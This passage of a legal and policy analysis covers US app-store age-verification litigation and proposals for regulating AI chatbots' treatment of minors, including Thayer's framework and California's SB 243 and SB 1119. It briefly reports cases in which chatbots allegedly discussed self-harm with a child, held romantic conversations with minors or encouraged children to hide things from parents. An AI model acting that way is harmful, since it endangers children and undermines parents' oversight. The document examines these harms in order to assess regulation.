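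Pitman also thought the law would fail intermediate scrutiny because Texas had offered no evidence connecting its methods to its goals. Nothing before him suggested that dictionary or weather apps damaged teenagers' mental health. He quoted Jones and Thayer's brief on suicides after chatbot conversations, but noted that Texas itself had never given those harms as its reason for the law. Texas could try to fix this weakness in its evidence at trial.

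Covering every app made Texas's law harder to defend in court. Pitman said that Texas could have limited the law to apps it had shown to be addictive. A narrower law would risk the same problem as Ohio's, unless legislators could define addictive apps by features such as endless scrolling rather than by their content.

The Fifth Circuit temporarily lifted the injunction on 28 May 2026 without giving reasons. Goldman objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that this made the decision almost impossible to appeal. The court explained its reasoning in an order on 4 June. The judges thought that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users pay with their data. They concluded that intermediate scrutiny was therefore the strictest standard that could apply, and that Texas would probably meet it. They also found that the exemptions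 were probably not content-based and that Pitman should not have blocked enforcement against everyone.

This supports Thayer's position, but it is a prediction about the appeal, not a final ruling. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the decision to lift the injunction. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026) objects that the court treated app stores as engaging only in commercial speech. The objection has force, because a teenager who cannot download a newspaper's app loses access to its journalism as well as its store listing.

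On 6 July, the Supreme Court declined without comment to intervene (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). At the Fifth Circuit's hearing on 4 August, the judges discussed whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall. They seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, according to Swift (2026, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*). CCIA (2026) said the judges were deciding whether Texas may enforce the law during the months or years the full case will take.

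### The other states and Congress

Only Texas's version of the law had taken effect by the summer of 2026. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reports that Utah and Louisiana postponed theirs to 2027. The states also differ on who can enforce the law and which apps and accounts it covers.

| State | Takes effect | Enforcement | Main differences from the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since 28 May 2026, during the appeal | Attorney general; private suits only through the state's consumer-protection law | Compulsory ratings; stores must check the parent's legal authority; no blanket consent for several downloads |
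| Utah | Mostly 6 May 2027 | Private lawsuits only | Covers existing accounts and many pre-loaded apps |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | No private lawsuits | Covers many pre-loaded apps and apps for connected devices |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | The operating system asks for the user's age; no proof of age or consent for each download |

CCIA also challenged Utah's law, but the two sides agreed to drop the case after Utah gave up its own power to enforce the law, so no court has ruled on it. Alabama passed a law in February 2026 that largely follows Utah's and Louisiana's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

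McDermott's *App store accountability acts* groups California's law with those of Texas, Utah and Louisiana, but California's works differently. The person setting up a device enters the user's age or birth date, and the operating system sends apps an age band. This avoids collecting identity documents, but it relies on that person being honest, and a teenager who sets up a phone without a parent can claim to be an adult.

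*App Store Accountability Act 2025*, a page run by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, lists a subcommittee's approval on 11 December 2025 as the federal bill's latest action. Thayer was still asking Congress to pass the bill in July 2026. The Senate text would override state laws related to its provisions, so families in Utah would lose their right to sue under the state's own law, and Utah had just made such suits the only way to enforce it. The Senate text would leave contract and tort law in place, so claims such as Garcia's for negligence and wrongful death could continue.

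## Accounts, parental controls and disclosure for chatbots

Thayer's chatbot proposals cover conversations with the chatbot, whereas the App Store Accountability Act mostly applies only up to the point of download. In his April 2026 paper, he asked Congress to impose four requirements.

### The April framework and the July revision

Chatbot companies would first have to make everyone, including adults, open an account before using the service. They would check each user's age at sign-up, which Thayer compares to checking ID at the door. They would then tie every minor's account to a parent or guardian, who could restrict what the child sees. Thayer borrows this idea, the custodial account, from banks and brokers.

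The fourth requirement is that companies publicly disclose the risks they have identified, their safeguards and how well those safeguards work. They might also have to report how many minors they detect, how long those minors spend on the service, and how often they type words such as "suicide", "depression", "anxiety", "sex" and "murder". Thayer adds that legislatures could require counts of romantic conversations with minors and of cases in which a chatbot encouraged a child to hide something from a parent. These counts would be more useful than word counts because they describe what the chatbot did.

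In their July paper for the America First Policy Institute, Burtell and Thayer propose making the disclosures quarterly. Each company would report the risks it has identified, the safeguards it has and how well they are working. The reports would include how often each risk occurs among minors, how often the company intervened and how often its systems missed a problem.

The custodial account also becomes more detailed. Parents could choose between weekly summaries and real-time alerts, and could set the content filters themselves, perhaps by typing an instruction that nothing should go beyond a PG-13 film. Instead of only counting the words on the April list for the public, the company would alert the parent when it detected them, which is far more intrusive.

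Burtell and Thayer would also let parents recover a child's conversations after the child's death without suing for them, and would protect employees who report unsafe practices to the government. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Releases New Report on Protecting Children from AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the parental right more broadly, as access to chats "especially in the event of their death". In Burtell and Thayer's paper, parents' access while the child is alive depends on the monitoring settings. Developers with few monthly users would be exempt, but they don't specify how few.

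The biggest change is in age checks. The July paper relies on the app store's age signal so that chatbot companies don't have to run a second system. That brings back the browser problem, because a chatbot's website would get no signal. The July paper also does not repeat the April rule that everyone must have an account, which would have covered children who use a browser.

### The free-speech argument

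Thayer begins by distinguishing chatbots from social media. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court described social media as the "modern public square" and struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off it. Thayer argues that a chatbot only responds to its user, and is no more a public square "than a child's diary". The diary is an unfortunate comparison, because a law that made people register before they could write in one would obviously burden speech.

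He also relies on *Moody*, where the majority said it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Thayer accepts that this language is not binding, but infers that chatbots may have weaker protection when they work more like tools than speakers. The Court only left open the question of such feeds, though, and chatbots may not fit the description, since companies train them to follow rules about content. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), for example, describes rules against romantic language and claims of consciousness. Such rules make a chatbot more like the moderated feeds that *Moody* treated as expression.

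Thayer has softened his reading of *TikTok v. Garland*. In December 2025 he told the House that the Court had "categorically rejected" First Amendment scrutiny of rules about algorithms, although the justices had assumed that such scrutiny applied. In the April paper, he says only that they "appeared skeptical" of TikTok's argument. He still goes too far in suggesting that a law may escape First Amendment review if its main justification is not about content. Courts usually still review such a law under the First Amendment, but they apply a less demanding test.

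These arguments concern the company's rights, but users also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not the foreign senders'. By that reasoning, an adult who asks ChatGPT about the French Revolution may have a right to the answer even if nobody counts as its speaker, and requiring an account first seems to burden that right much as the card requirement did.

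Thayer's papers don't answer this argument well for adults. The argument may still fail against the sign-up rule, because the postal law singled out political material and the rule would cover every subject. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* also casts doubt on the argument, because a right to receive speech may not help users if a chatbot's output is not speech.

Thayer argues that courts protect anonymity mainly because people fear retaliation or ostracism, and that this fear is "diminished or even nonexistent" when the other party is a robot. But other people can sometimes read the conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes trained reviewers who help to detect signs of serious self-harm among teenagers. Officials can also request conversations, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content between January and June 2026.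 That is a small number for a service of ChatGPT's size, but an adult asking about a drug habit still has a reason to stay anonymous.

Thayer supports the sign-up rule with an analogy from property law. Under the attractive nuisance doctrine, a landowner can be liable for keeping something dangerous that entices children onto the property, such as a swimming pool, so a careful owner builds a fence. Thayer compares requiring an account to building that fence. The doctrine supports a duty to take precautions when a company knows that children will use its product. It is less useful against a free-speech challenge, because a pool contains no speech and the doctrine determines who is liable after an injury. An account requirement also offers little protection without a reliable age check, since a child can sign up with a false birth date.

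Thayer bases the age check on *Paxton*, in which Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a state's powers include the "ordinary and appropriate means" of exercising them. Thomas listed things that already require proof of age, including alcohol, tattoos, handgun licences and marriage. Thayer concludes that a state may check ages online if it could restrict a similar product offline. But in each of Thomas's examples, the check enforces a lawful age limit. In *Paxton*, too, Texas could already forbid selling minors material that is obscene for them.

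No such limit applies to a 15-year-old who wants help with chemistry, and Thayer doesn't propose one. He calls this a "slight complication" and suggests that states could rely on their power to protect children from unfair or deceptive business practices. That power would justify action against a chatbot that poses as a licensed therapist, but it is a weak basis for checking every chatbot user's age. The only age limit to enforce would be the custodial-account rule, so the age check can be no more secure than that rule.

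To defend custodial accounts, Thayer quotes Thomas on the founding generation's belief that parents had "absolute authority" over their children. He does not mention that the passage comes from Thomas's dissent in *Brown*, the violent video games case. Justice Antonin Scalia answered Thomas in the majority opinion, writing that laws requiring parental consent for speech "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". Lower courts must follow the majority opinion. Thayer predicts that a more originalist Court will revisit the question, which is possible.

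Thayer's offline comparisons are also uneven. Minors do need an adult to hold stocks and bonds for them, but for libraries he cites only a parent's right to decide what suits the family, which doesn't require a librarian to report what a teenager reads. A law that required companies to offer filters and time limits, without making every child link an account, would be easier to defend.

Thayer is more careful about disclosure. He thinks the government can safely require companies to report counts under *Zauderer*, but that making a company call its own service "harmful to minors" could bring stricter review. The July paper's first question falls between the two, because a company must judge what qualifies as a risk before reporting it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies report on the risks their services posed to children. Neither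 paper discusses that decision.

### Would the information help parents?

Word counts are legally safer because they require little judgement, but for the same reason they are a poor measure of danger. A student writing about *Macbeth* will type "murder", and one revising biology will type "sex". The list also misses real emergencies. One of Adam Raine's most alarming messages in the July paper contains none of the listed words. Neither does the Character.AI bot's remark to J.F. about harming itself, which a count of the child's own words would leave out anyway. Thayer offers the words only as examples, but a longer list would produce more false alarms, and parents who keep getting alerts about schoolwork may stop reading them.

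The quarterly questions are better designed. To report how often its system misses a dangerous conversation, a company would have to check a sample of the conversations the system had marked as safe. But Burtell and Thayer propose no common definitions or outside audit, so each company could decide what counted as an intervention or a miss.

Monitoring could also deter teenagers from seeking help if they know that typing "depressed" will alert a parent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026) notes that many young people ask chatbots about sexuality, health or relationships because they feel unable to discuss them at home. It cites a finding that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental-health advice. An alert could be dangerous for a child with an abusive parent, and Burtell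 and Thayer include no exception for such cases.

ITIF criticizes bills in Congress and the states, not Thayer, and agrees with him that parental controls should be central. It objects to age checks for all users because the more accurate methods are more invasive and some adults have no government ID. It also opposes stored logs of children's chats, bans for minors and time limits set by law. Instead of compulsory checks, it wants a "child flag" that parents can switch on once per device to notify apps and websites that the user is a minor.

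Thayer's papers answer some of these objections. They propose no ban or legal time limit, they let families choose different settings, and fewer companies would handle proof of age under the July paper's plan to use the app-store signal. Detailed monitoring and a bereaved parent's access would both require storing children's conversations, but the papers do not address the risks of doing so. They also treat ChatGPT and AI companions alike, whereas ITIF wants lawmakers to distinguish general-purpose chatbots from products designed to simulate a relationship.

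Alerts limited to serious danger would keep much of the safety benefit and intrude less on privacy. Burtell and Thayer would let parents choose that setting, but would also let them choose much closer surveillance.

### What companies have done voluntarily

Burtell and Thayer write that the voluntary approach "has failed". The evidence for this is strong for the period their four cases cover. In Adam Raine's case, flagged messages rose from about two a week in December 2024 to 20 a week by April 2025, according to the complaint, and no warning reached his parents.

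OpenAI has done more since his parents sued. In October 2025 it disclosed that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week expressed suicidal intent, though Burtell and Thayer point out that this was a one-off release that did not separate minors from adults. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* says that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* reports that the updated model met those standards 91% of the time in a test on self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI set the standards itself, and a 9% failure rate is still worrying in conversations about suicide.

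OpenAI has also introduced parental controls and age-estimation software. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically given a teen version to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. Parents who link accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm or eating disorders, but they can't read the conversations by default. These controls resemble the lighter settings in the July paper, except that families have to opt in. Semafor notes that teenagers have little incentive to connect a parent's account. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well ChatGPT detects teenagers who are logged out or give a false age.

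Character.AI went further, announcing in late October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The ban would prevent the kind of conversation at issue in J.F.'s case, provided the company can tell who is under 18.

These changes came after families had sued chatbot companies and the FTC had begun investigating them. The timing supports the claim that companies improved their products once they were under pressure, which is narrower than Burtell and Thayer's claim. It also supports Thayer's case for liability. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve chatbots.

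Companies have been slower to publish results. OpenAI now includes tests of under-18 safeguards in its system cards, the safety documents it issues for its models. Its transparency page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation for the first half of 2026, but gives no figures on minors' conversations about self-harm. The tests cover only prepared cases. Parents still cannot learn how often real children receive a harmful reply, so Burtell and Thayer's complaint about disclosure remains justified.

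### A ban in Congress and two laws in California

Legislators have pursued other approaches, some much stricter than Thayer's.

| Measure | Treatment of minors | What users or the public must be told | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtell and Thayer's framework | Parent-linked account by default | Quarterly data on risks, safeguards and results | Proposal |
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for under-18s | That a chatbot is not human or a licensed professional | Through Senate committee; no floor vote |
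| California SB 243 | Break reminders and limits on sexual material for known minors | Suicide protocol; yearly crisis-referral counts from July 2027 | In force |
| California SB 1119 | Time limits and other defaults that only a parent can change | Child safety policy; audit summaries | Signed; main duties start July 2027 |

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would require age verification for AI companions to keep minors off them. His office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Civil-liberties groups call its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting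 with AI*.

The ban would override parents who think an AI companion is suitable for their child, a decision Thayer wants to leave to parents. It would also give age checks a definite limit to enforce, as in *Paxton*, but only if the ban itself were constitutional. Courts are more likely to consider a law content-based if it applies only to chatbots that simulate friendship than if it covers every chatbot.

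SB 243, which California enacted in October 2025, requires no account, age check or link to a parent. It does require companies to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to publish its details (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Burtell and Thayer were therefore not quite right when they wrote in July that no company had to give parents information about risks and safeguards. The law also lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The July paper does not explain how anyone would enforce its own requirements.

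SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is closer to Thayer's framework. It requires companies to determine users' ages, mainly through a signal from the device or app store, or to give everyone the child protections. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default limits are one hour per session and two hours a day, which a parent can change. Larger companies must also undergo independent audits, and an injured child can sue.

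OpenAI supported the bill (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*), but the law still regulates the chatbot's behaviour in a way that Burtell and Thayer avoid. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively or discouraging the child from confiding in a suitable adult. Compared with a parental dashboard, these rules more directly address what J.F. and Sewell Setzer experienced, but they invite a stronger free-speech challenge because they concern what the chatbot says.

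Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law's text is less strict. If the threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child about any alert. After a death or serious self-harm linked to conversations with the chatbot, the company must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

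SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminders. These duties appear to end on 1 January 2027, six months before the main replacements take effect. During that gap, the suicide protocol would still apply, but the rule against sexual material for minors would not.
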